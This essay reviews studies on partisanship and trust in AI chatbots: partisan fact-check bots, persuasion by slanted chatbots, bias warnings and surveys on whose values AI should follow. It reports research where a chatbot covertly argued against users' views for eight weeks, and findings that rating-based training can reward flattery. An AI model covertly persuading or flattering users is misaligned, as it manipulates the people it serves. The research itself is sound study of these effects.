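The studies are easier to reconcile if agreement raises approval less and less as it increases. An AI that opposes people's views loses a lot of approval. One that includes their views regains most of it, as the balanced answers did in PARETO, and further agreement brings a small gain, no gain or a slight loss. The point where more agreement stops helping probably depends on the task, since counterarguments are useful to someone deciding how to invest but may not be to someone complaining about a senator.

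Developers train models on people's ratings, so whether people favour answers they agree with affects how the models behave. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them toward false beliefs or toward actions at odds with their own values. PARETO's results suggest that the effect of training depends heavily on who rates the answers. If people from both sides rate the same answers, a balanced answer averages 0.685 and a one-sided one about 0.61, so training would favour balance. But if each user rates only the replies to their own opinions, a reply that agrees with them averages 0.745, and training would favour flattery.

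## Do people choose and believe an AI on their own side?

Survey participants rate whichever chatbot the researchers give them, but in ordinary life people choose a chatbot and then decide how much of its answer to accept. Politics could affect either decision without affecting the other. In American studies so far, people's politics have had a clear effect on which AI they choose but much less effect on whether they believe it, except when they were told beforehand whose side it was on.

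### Choosing a fact-checker

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 American adults choose between two chatbots for checking political headlines. The menu named some of the news outlets each bot would search, but didn't call either bot liberal or conservative. One list included *The Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones*, and the other included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. Among liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

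Liberals look more partisan on those figures, but conservatives look more partisan when both groups are compared with moderates, 75.4% of whom also picked the left-leaning bot. Liberals were 13 percentage points more likely than moderates to pick it, and conservatives were 40 points less likely. It's hard to say which comparison is fairer, because the choice was partly about particular outlets, and a conservative who likes Fox News may still not want Breitbart checking facts.

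The participants received the same four dollars whether or not their bot was right, so they lost no money by choosing one on their own side. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises another experiment, in which researchers paid participants for accurate answers. Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This doesn't prove that anyone sacrificed accuracy for politics, because a Republican who thinks Claude is left-wing may also sincerely expect it to get more things wrong. Habit seems to matter too, since 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

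People also make this choice in public on the social network X, where anyone can reply to a post and ask Grok, or the AI search engine Perplexity, whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analyses the roughly 1.6 million such requests made in English from February to September 2025. Rand reports that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Grok belongs to the same company as X and is easy to find there, but that is equally true for users of both parties.

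Any Republicans who chose Grok expecting it to favor their side were mistaken. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. The choice of bot could still matter for a particular post, since the two gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts they had both checked.

Asking Grok is also weak evidence of trusting it. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) used an LLM to sort 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026. It classified about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users were apparently tagging Grok to mock the person who wrote the post. Others might pick Grok because of someone else's politics, expecting the Republican they are arguing with to accept its verdict.

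If each party does settle on its own AI, the systems' answers could grow more different, because developers train models on feedback from users. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one copy on feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a 90% Republican audience. Across three families of models, the copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. The audiences were deliberately extreme, and nobody has shown that commercial models are diverging in this way. Developers can also prevent most of the divergence by training each model on feedback from the whole population instead of its own audience, which reduced the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8% in a smaller test.

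### Believing the other side's bot

He and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants did not choose their bot. They asked 412 adults to rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Half of the headlines were true. A separate group of 356 people judged that half suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. Each participant then checked four headlines with the left-leaning bot and four with the right-leaning one, in random order, and rated each headline again after at least one exchange. The 293 people who had chosen a bot followed the same procedure but used that bot for all eight headlines.

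Both bots ran on GPT-5.1. The researchers gave each one a political persona and limited its web searches to outlets on one side, though it was also supposed to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where it could. Every answer opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and blue or red badges marked the politics of the sources. Participants could see that the sources and wording leaned to one side, but both bots usually reached the correct verdict.

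When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points among people who used both bots and by 1.09 points among people who had chosen theirs. Correctly rejecting a false headline lowered trust by 0.78 and 0.85 points. The bot's politics mattered much less. He and colleagues express the size of these differences with a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(A is higher than B) − P(A is lower than B)

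δ measures how much the values in one set of results tend to exceed those in another. It is 0 if the sets are alike and 1 if every value in the first is higher than every value in the second. In the first experiment, δ was 0.47 between trust in true headlines before and after a correct verdict. It was 0.11 between the gain in trust from a bot on the reader's side and the gain from a bot on the other side. The two comparisons aren't quite alike, but the verdict clearly affected trust more than the bot's politics did.

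Participants also followed the bots' wrong verdicts, so this doesn't show that they set politics aside in favour of the truth. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Participants seem to have deferred to both bots without being very good at telling when either was wrong.

The bot's politics mattered most for true headlines that favored the other side. When a bot confirmed one of these headlines, readers' trust in the headline rose less if they thought the bot's politics were far from their own than if they thought it was moderate. This caution is sensible, because a conservative learns little when a left-wing bot confirms good news for Democrats, which she would expect it to do anyway. By the same reasoning, she should also discount a left-wing bot's rejection of good news for Republicans, but He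 and colleagues found no such effect for false headlines.

This exception also depends on where readers placed the bot politically, which the researchers could influence but not assign. Readers who find a bot convincing may decide for that reason that it shares their politics (social projection). The overall comparison between bots (δ = 0.11) doesn't have this problem because it uses the lean the researchers gave each bot.

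Other studies of AI fact-checking fit the main result. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) found that an AI fact-check could do more than traditional methods to discourage Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans. This may be because a machine seems less like an opponent than a journalist does, as it did to some readers in Huh and colleagues' study of news articles.

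### When nobody mentions the slant

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave people even less information about the chatbot's politics. It randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot and told them only that they would be talking to an AI. The participants discussed two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They also played a mayor dividing a city's money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

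On the budget task, participants took a good deal of advice from chatbots on the other side. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and spent the money on veterans and public safety. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4. Each group moved about 8.4% of the budget in the direction of the chatbot's politics. These changes are measured from participants' own first drafts, so the chatbot's slant may not account for all of them, but most of the differences from the neutral group were statistically significant.

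The results on the obscure topics were less consistent. The conservative chatbot made members of both parties less supportive of policies that liberals usually favour, but the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on support for those policies. The neutral chatbot had already moved people in the liberal direction on these policies, so the liberal one may have had little room to move people further.

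Only 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and those who did were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. The participants also had no other source to consult, and many knew nothing about the subjects they were discussing, so noticing the bias may not have helped them work out what an unbiased chatbot would say.

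The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Newer models might be more persuasive, or their slant might be harder to notice, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current products. The numbers also come from conversations that the researchers arranged, and in everyday use people may rarely discuss the topic on which a chatbot is slanted.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to test whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved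 opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation on the subject. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had too few opportunities to discuss the policy. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy, 40% of that group never saw it mentioned.

### A warning before the conversation

In the studies so far, users had to work out the chatbot's politics for themselves, if they noticed them at all. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison told people about the bias in advance. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen.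 Each person then had three exchanges with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions:

- A control group saw no message.
- A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them, with no mention of a direction.
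- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party.
- A fourth group read the same warning, plus information linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party.

Both versions gave true information about Altman. Republicans read that he had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his million-dollar donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

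In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The reduction in persuasion from the stronger warning was therefore

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

The figure for the milder warning was 23%. The warning about bias in no particular direction made no detectable difference. In the control group, 34.4% of people abandoned their belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning.

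People who read the stronger warning also wrote longer messages and argued more. To measure arguing, DiGiuseppe and Robison had an LLM pick which of two conversations had the more argumentative participant, then used thousands of these comparisons to score each conversation. They found little sign that people who had read a warning lost interest or simply dismissed what ChatGPT wrote.

The experiment shows that people are harder to persuade when they think an AI is against them. It can't show whether they are easier to persuade when they think it is on their side, because no group read that ChatGPT favoured their own party.

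### Loyalty or ordinary doubt?

DiGiuseppe and Robison think the extra arguing best fits motivated reasoning, because they had expected people who merely doubted the source to put in less effort. But if party loyalty makes people resist, the most loyal should resist most, as Taber and Lodge's most committed students did with arguments about gun control. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significantly stronger effect among strong partisans or among people who especially disliked the other party.

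That result is only weak evidence against motivated reasoning, because comparing an effect between groups takes far more data than detecting the effect. The stronger warning's effect was 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.086. If strong and weak partisans each made up half the sample, the standard error of the difference between their effects would be about twice as large, or 0.17. The difference would then have to be about 0.34 points, as large as the overall effect, to be statistically significant. Even if the true effect were 0.51 points for strong partisans and 0.17 for weak ones, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

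People can also resist without any loyalty, simply because a doubtful source deserves less weight. Imagine a reader who thinks that an honest adviser would argue against one of her beliefs 80% of the time if the belief was wrong and 20% of the time if it was right. She also thinks there is some probability b that this particular adviser would argue against it regardless. When the adviser does so, the odds that she is wrong should be multiplied by

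[b + 0.8(1 − b)] / [b + 0.2(1 − b)]

If she has no suspicions, b is 0 and the odds become four times as high. If b is 0.13, they become only 2.7 times as high, which means the argument has lost 28% of its weight, measured in log-odds. The experiment used a different scale, and 0.13 was chosen to reproduce its result. Still, the calculation shows that a little suspicion is enough to cause a drop this large, so a reader with no party could react as strongly as the participants did.

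This explanation works well only when the adviser argues in the direction of its bias. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left, then see it argue against rent control. A left-leaning source would have more reason to defend the policy, so she should find the argument more convincing, not less. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings still had an effect when they accounted for whether the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party. People may have concluded that ChatGPT was unreliable in general, or that it was an opponent, without working out which position its bias would favor.

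The extra arguing is also ambiguous, because someone who has just read that a source is biased has good reason to question it more closely, which takes more words than agreeing. The format may also have encouraged resistance, since ChatGPT was arguing with people about a belief they had just stated. In Little and Nunnari's experiments, having to argue a side produced more motivated reasoning than party labels did.

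Warnings that don't mention a party can help show whether people resist an AI out of party loyalty or more general doubt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that labeling a chatbot as AI had almost no effect on persuasion. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 among people who saw the label and by 12.6 among those who didn't, though nearly everyone remembered the label afterwards. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a general warning before a conversation gave some protection. So people can become harder to persuade without being told that the AI belongs to the other party, as long as the warning gives them a reason to doubt it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning may have failed because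 it was so mild, describing AI systems as "helpful tools" that developers design to be balanced.

A better test would add a group warned that ChatGPT favours their own party. If the warning also made them harder to persuade, that would suggest people distrust biased sources in general. If it made no difference or made them easier to persuade, people's reaction to bias would depend on which party it favours.

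### Showing a lean and announcing one

In a study by He and colleagues, people believed bots from the other side almost as readily as bots from their own. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a partisan warning made people clearly harder to persuade. These results are compatible because participants in the two studies had learned different things about the AI.

| Study | What people learned about the AI's politics | What happened to belief |
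| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher and colleagues | Nothing beyond what they noticed in its answers | Members of both parties often moved toward the chatbot's position |
| He and colleagues | Which outlets it used, plus the lean in its answers | Both bots changed trust by similar amounts |
| Renault and colleagues | The model's name, or no name | The parties responded differently to Grok when they knew its name |
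| DiGiuseppe and Robison | That it was biased toward the other party | Persuasion fell by 23% to 28% |

When readers have to infer a chatbot's lean from its answers, they see its arguments at the same time as the evidence of bias. The arguments may be good, and readers may not think of the lean as a reason to reject them. A warning about bias that comes before the answers shapes how readers interpret everything that follows. It also implies that the chatbot can't be fully trusted, even though a chatbot that prefers certain sources, such as Fox News, may still be honest.

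The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from both Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. When the researchers disclosed which model had produced a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. Naming the model therefore divides people only when they already associate it with a side, as many Americans do with Grok.

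Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, found a similar contrast with 1,000 people and 21 political headlines. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy, and another saw political bias labels from the service GroundNews. ChatGPT's assessments influenced people across the political spectrum, though not all to the same degree. The bias labels raised people's ratings more for headlines that suited their politics than for headlines that didn't. When the researchers reversed the bias labels for a third group, this advantage shrank or became a disadvantage. Since the headlines were the same, people must have been responding at least partly to the labels.

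These studies don't completely isolate the effect of the announcement. The participants who checked headlines had only a rating to defend, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were defending opinions about the economy, and people may resist more in that case whatever the label. Names of outlets such as Breitbart are also a kind of label, so He and colleagues did not test content alone. The studies also disagree less than they first appear to, because ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect even after the stronger warning.

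A better design varies an AI's party label independently of what it says. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* did this for conversations about political issues. It gave GPT-4.1 the identity of either the participant's party or the other party, and separately instructed it to agree or disagree with the participant. Some participants therefore talked with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, or one from the other party that agreed. Using the same design with factual claims would show whether people believe an AI because of its party label or because of what it says.

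### When the label comes from a politician

Outside experiments, politicians often supply the labels. Vice President JD Vance has said that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, accuses Vance of making a possible exception for Elon Musk. Readers may become more suspicious of ChatGPT if they trust Vance, or of Grok if they trust Molloy.

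DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings only partly imitate such elite cues, because no politician delivered them. A Democrat who distrusts Vance might trust a chatbot more because he complained about it. If so, a cue from a Republican politician would make Republicans less willing to believe the AI and Democrats more willing, and the gap between them would grow.

In the experiment's control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After the partisan warnings, more people in both parties said so, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. This happened because each side read a warning tailored to it. Outside the experiment, complaints about AI also come from both sides. Trump has called AI "woke", Democrats such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have warned that it automates human prejudice, and left-wing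 activists have urged people to quit ChatGPT over its maker's political donations. If people in both parties listen only to their own side's complaints, both groups could come to see the same chatbot as biased against them. This is one possible explanation for the similarly low trust that Shin found in both parties.

DiGiuseppe and Robison measured the effect of a single warning straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long it lasts. Beyond the belief under discussion, the stronger warning also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations, and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general. Such warnings could therefore have more effect on whether people use a chatbot than on whether they believe it. People who stop asking a chatbot questions can't discover that its answers are sound, as sceptical users still can.

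## Whose values do people say AI should follow?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who rated, chose or argued with a chatbot. In a few studies, people instead said what an AI system should follow. They mostly agree on broad goals such as accuracy, and on procedures such as democracy for settling the rest. They also tend to expect those procedures to produce outcomes they favour, and their support drops when they have to imagine outcomes that go against them.

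### Seven ways to settle a moral dispute

Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about 1,000 American online workers on how society should deal with moral disagreement. They define a reflection mechanism as a procedure for working out what to value or do, such as a vote, a debate or a long period of thought. They wanted to know whether people who will never agree about abortion might still agree on a way of deciding about it. If so, developers could align AI to that procedure instead of picking a side.

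About 20% of participants strongly agreed that abortion is immoral early in pregnancy, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs in the next ten years. Most of those who accepted abortion said they would still accept it if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious.

Each participant then rated seven ways of finishing a sentence that began "A good social policy":

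- comes from a representative body of the people, such as an elected government
- comes from a team of world-class experts
- makes people as happy as possible
- has the consent of most people
- has the approval of my friends and family
- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

On average, people agreed with all seven options, though only slightly for experts and for friends and family. This broad agreement isn't very informative by itself, because people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. When respondents had to pick a favourite, they chose democracy most often.

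### Expecting to win

The researchers also asked participants whether each procedure would produce results more or less like their own views. On average, participants expected every procedure to produce results a bit more like their own views. This looks like social projection onto a procedure rather than a person.

Both sides can't be right about a single yes-or-no question. If abortion law moves toward one side, for example, it moves away from the other. Over many questions, though, a mild version of the expectation is reasonable, at least for democracy. If 60% of the public is on one side of an issue, a randomly chosen person has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. That chance is above half for every issue that isn't evenly split, so a typical voter should expect to agree with majority decisions somewhat more often than not.

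That argument doesn't work for experts or for long reflection. In those cases, people may reason as believers do about God and expect anyone with good judgment to agree with them.

People who expected a procedure to favour their views also supported it more. The correlations were positive for all seven procedures but below 0.5, so differences in expectation accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in support (0.5² = 0.25). Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that projection explains only some of the support.

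Expecting to win could explain more of people's support for democracy than the correlations suggest, because a correlation reflects only differences between people. If everyone supported democracy purely because they expected to win, and all expected it equally strongly, expectation would have no correlation with support even though it was the only reason for it. Since the vast majority of participants gave similar answers about what they expected, the researchers needed a way to change the expectation.

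### Supposing the opposite result

In a thought experiment, participants imagined a future society in which everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, has their physical needs met, considers all perspectives and wants to find the best solution. Most of the procedures became more popular in this setting. Participants then had to suppose that the procedures in this society led to the opposite of their own view, first in general and then on abortion.

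Respondents' support fell when the result went against them, and it fell further on abortion. Even then, they agreed on average with six of the seven procedures, all except asking friends and family.

So support for these procedures doesn't rest entirely on projection. People didn't support democracy only because they expected to win, since their support didn't end when they learned they had lost. But the result clearly mattered to them, and it mattered more once they had a particular issue in mind.

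An imagined defeat of this kind is also easier to accept than a real one. If a society of extremely wise people disagrees with you, that is a reason to think you're wrong. Suppose a participant is sure of her view with probability c, and thinks the wise society reaches the right answer with probability w. After learning that it disagrees with her, she should believe that

P(she is right) = c(1 − w) / [c(1 − w) + (1 − c)w]

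If c is 0.8 and w is 0.9, her confidence drops from 80% to about 31%. She can keep supporting the procedure because it has probably corrected her mistake. If c is 0.99, she stays about 92% confident and concludes that the society is probably wrong. Support would then fall most on the issues where people are most certain, which may explain why it fell further on abortion, even without any effect of party loyalty.

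People who lose an election rarely think the winners are wiser than they are, so they lack that reason to defer. The participants also only had to say whether the policy would be good, and none had to live under it. Those who had just approved of democracy in the earlier scenarios may also have wanted to appear consistent.

### Who does the deciding?

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested their first result with a second survey later in 2022. They reversed the order of the answer options for some participants and asked others how good the policy would be instead of whether they agreed with it. Neither change made much difference, so people probably didn't approve in the first survey just out of a habit of agreeing. A reminder to answer truthfully didn't change the results either.

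Support did fall, as before, when the procedure produced the opposite of the participant's view on abortion. It also fell when the decision-makers had different political or moral views from the participant, and when the question reminded participants that people have flaws.

The drop for decision-makers with different politics is the closest these surveys come to a test of partisanship, but it has at least two explanations. Participants may have guessed that people who disagree with them would decide against them, or they may have thought such people were worse at deciding. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the first is only a realistic version of what participants expected of their own side.

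Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then replaced the wise humans in the imagined society with "benevolent AIs" that were just as smart, educated, open-minded and well-meaning. Support for the procedures was much lower. The same people might therefore accept a debate about abortion among human experts but reject one among AIs that follows the same rules.

This makes the first survey weaker evidence about alignment than it seemed, because its respondents had approved of procedures run by humans. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe think people will hand power to a procedure as long as humans they trust control it. Both still favour aligning AI to such procedures, partly because people agree more about ways to resolve conflicts than about particular moral questions.

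### Instructions for a future AI

In their third survey, published in 2023 under the same main title, *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, the team asked directly about AI. They described three imaginary systems, all much smarter than people: a personal assistant, a government adviser that drafts laws, and a robot employee. Each was "neither good nor evil" and very good at following its instructions. One sample question for the assistant was whether it would be morally acceptable for the user to have an abortion, and one for the adviser was whether abortion should be legal.

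Such systems were hard to describe to people in late 2022 or earlier. In the first four trial runs, participants' examples of what the AIs could do showed that they hadn't understood the description. Participants understood the fifth version, and 1,000 Americans then judged five possible sets of instructions. The researchers asked how the AI should be designed and how much people would trust it.

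| What the AI's instructions should be | How people rated it |
| --- | --- |
| Consider many possible outcomes and choose the one that is best for society | Highest overall, and high for all three systems |
| Ask a wide range of people what they prefer | In between |
| Do what the users would do if they had a very long time to think | In between |
| Follow only the users' own values | High, except for the government adviser |
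| Do whatever the company that made the AI wants | Lowest, especially on trust |

The most popular instruction, "best for society", also commits the AI to the least. It doesn't mention abortion, taxes or anything else that people disagree about, so a supporter and an opponent of abortion can each imagine the AI agreeing with them. The researchers acknowledge this with what they call a silly example, in which people of different religions would all happily let God settle their moral disputes because each expects God to be on their side.

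The researchers see this agreement as an advantage, since people who agree on a target have less reason to fight over who controls the AI. But the agreement might not last once the AI answers a question about an issue like abortion. Earlier surveys asked people to suppose that a human society had decided against them. This survey didn't ask them to suppose the same of the AI, so nobody knows whether the instruction would still have been the most popular choice.

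The result is also a little puzzling because people in the second survey disliked having AIs make society's decisions. In the third, they preferred the instruction that leaves the most to the AI's judgment. One explanation is that the third survey assumed the AI would exist and asked only how to instruct it, while the second invited a comparison with humans. The second also described AIs making all the decisions, which is more alarming than a single AI giving advice.

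Following the users' values was a popular choice for a personal assistant but much less popular for a policy adviser. That seems sensible, because an official would use the adviser, but everyone else would have to live with the resulting laws. The official might also belong to the party a respondent opposes, but the survey didn't mention that possibility, so it can't show how much it would matter.

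The company's wishes ranked low, which is awkward for developers because they choose what their models follow. But "whatever the company wants" sounds arbitrary, and people who rejected it might accept principles that a company had published and explained. The survey didn't offer that option, and it didn't name any companies.

All three surveys were done before ChatGPT's release or soon after, and the participants weren't nationally representative. The team didn't design the surveys to compare parties. In the first survey, people's moral beliefs fell into two clusters, and those who thought abortion immoral were less likely to object to eating meat or closing a border. The clusters looked roughly conservative and progressive, but the team couldn't check this because it didn't know the participants' politics.

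### Four goals in Germany and the United States

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did record party and ideology in the surveys for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, which they ran in March 2024 with 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans. They asked how important four goals were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very):

- accurate and reliable information
- measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content
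- efforts to reduce bias and ensure "fairness and equity" across groups of people
- encouragement of positive values through an aspirational picture of society

They then ran regressions, which estimate how much a rating changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. Ideology ran from 1 (liberal in the US, left in Germany) to 7 (conservative or right), so a negative coefficient means that people further right gave the goal less importance. The party coefficients compare Democrats with all other Americans, and Green supporters with all other Germans. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

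| Goal | Average, US | Average, Germany | Ideology, US | Ideology, Germany | Democrats, US | Greens, Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | −0.05* | −0.12* | +0.04 | +0.30* |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | −0.04 | −0.10* | +0.16 | +0.31* |
| Less bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | −0.11* | −0.16* | +0.05 | +0.40* |
| Aspirational portrayals | 4.55 | 4.43 | +0.02 | −0.13* | +0.26* | +0.32* |

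Among Americans, ideology mattered most for reducing bias. Moving from the liberal to the conservative end of the scale takes six steps, so the predicted difference is

6 × 0.11 = 0.66 points

That is a noticeable gap, slightly larger than the 0.53 points between women and men. But conservatives and liberals both want less bias in AI. With other factors held constant, an American at the conservative end of the scale would still rate the goal at about 5.2 out of 7.

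Germans differed more by politics than Americans did. For reducing bias, the predicted gap between a Green at the left end of the scale and a supporter of another party at the right end is 1.36 points (6 × 0.16 + 0.40), compared with 0.71 points for the corresponding American gap.

Liberal and conservative Americans gave the goal of aspirational portrayals about the same importance, although Democrats gave it slightly more than other people did. The paper's text describes ideology as significant for this goal in the US and gives a coefficient of 0.15, but that number is the difference between the American and German coefficients. Adding it to the German coefficient of −0.13 gives an American coefficient of 0.02, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

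Respondents may have had different societies in mind, though. The question mentions "positive societal values" without naming any, so a liberal could think of diversity and a conservative of strong families. The word "equity" hints more clearly at which side might like the result, which could be why ideology mattered more for opinions on reducing bias. This is a guess, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't ask people what they had in mind.

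The party coefficients probably understate the gap between Democrats and Republicans. They show only what party adds after controlling for ideology, and the comparison group includes independents as well as Republicans. People also rated each goal separately, so they could give all four a 7 without deciding what an AI should do when goals conflict, such as whether it should state an accurate fact that makes one group look bad.

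### What people mean by truth

Respondents who write their own instructions reveal more about what they have in mind. In the responses that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, from a dataset called PRISM, 49% of people asked for truthfulness and nobody asked for the opposite. The researchers measure how controversial a value is like this:

Controversy = smaller of (requests, rejections) / all mentions

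The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when as many people reject a value as request it. For truthfulness the score is 0 (0/729), so people apparently did not disagree about it.

Most people wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Of those who wrote more, some wanted the AI to collect all sides and leave the conclusion to them. Others wanted reliable sources, expert consensus or peer-reviewed science. A smaller group wanted unpopular facts, or facts they thought someone was censoring. On a disputed medical treatment, the first of these three groups would expect arguments for and against, the second would expect the medical consensus, and the third might take that consensus as evidence that the AI was hiding something.

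In one of 50 conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, a participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, got factually correct replies and considered them propaganda. One conversation can't show how common this reaction is.

People also mean different things by "unbiased." Of the respondents who named a source of bias, some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one. They could all agree that AI should be neutral and still disagree about which answers are neutral.

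On safety, people disagreed about the means. Protection from danger or harm came up in 329 responses, and nobody opposed it. Guardrails, the restrictions that developers put on a model to prevent harm, came up in 162, of which 106 were in favour, 18 mixed and 38 against, giving a controversy score of 0.23. Opponents called the restrictions censorship or complained about "political correctness", while some of those with mixed feelings had seen a model refuse something harmless, such as their own fiction.

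Hardly anyone mentioned procedure. The researchers' list of values included democracy, but none of the 1,500 responses mentioned it, although it was the favourite in the 2022 survey. The two results are compatible because the PRISM question was about the AI's character and behaviour, not about who should decide them. Together, they suggest that people approve of democratic control when someone offers it but don't think of it otherwise.

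All these counts depend on how the researchers read the responses. When a second person independently classified a tenth of them, the agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So two people using the same definitions often disagreed about which values a response expressed. The demographic analysis covered gender, education and region but not politics, so it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats mean different things by truth.

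### Principles for oneself and for the country

People might want one thing from their own chatbot and another from a chatbot that everybody uses. *Beyond Preferences* tested this with two constitutions, each a list of ten principles for an AI to follow. LLMs drafted the first using only people's choices between pairs of answers, and its principles were largely about style. For the second, they also used people's reasons for their choices and the general wishes in PRISM, and its principles dealt more with safety, ethics and fairness.

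Of 51 Americans who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the broader one for themselves and 10 preferred the one about style. When they chose for the US population, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie. Participants mentioned fairness and safety more often and tone less often when choosing for the country, but the overall result barely changed.

The participants also rated how acceptable each constitution would be to a pluralistic community, and only 25 rated the broader one higher. Since 40 had chosen it for the country, at least 15 did so without thinking it would be more widely acceptable than the alternative. They may have put other qualities first, such as accuracy. Others may have assumed that what suited them would suit everyone.

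Another, less interesting explanation is that the two constitutions differed mainly in how much they covered, and neither was associated with a political side. A conservative therefore had no reason to want one for herself and fear the other for the country. Choosing for everybody becomes difficult when, for example, one constitution stresses equality between groups and the other stresses tradition, but the study didn't include such a pair. It also had few participants and didn't report results by party.

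Another 50 people rated individual principles without knowing which constitution they came from. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 4.57 for principles from the constitution about style and 4.44 for those from the broader one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Factual accuracy, the most common reason for choosing between whole constitutions, ranked only tenth among the 20 principles. People agree with nearly any reasonable principle when they see it alone, and reveal their priorities only when they have to choose.

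### From words to cases

Across these studies, people agree less as the question gets more specific, but some agreement remains. Support for procedures fell when they led to an unwelcome decision about abortion, but most procedures still had more support than opposition. Nobody who mentioned protection from harm opposed it, but about a quarter of those who mentioned guardrails rejected them. The ratings of chatbot answers in PARETO fit this pattern, since readers called one-sided answers fair when they agreed with them.

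These comparisons involve different people answering different questions. None of the studies had the same people first agree on a target for an AI and then read answers from a model that follows it. Larger surveys don't necessarily help, because they are often about something else. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, asked how governments should regulate AI, including whether to put innovation or public safety first. Someone can have a firm view on that without having any view about whose values a model should have.

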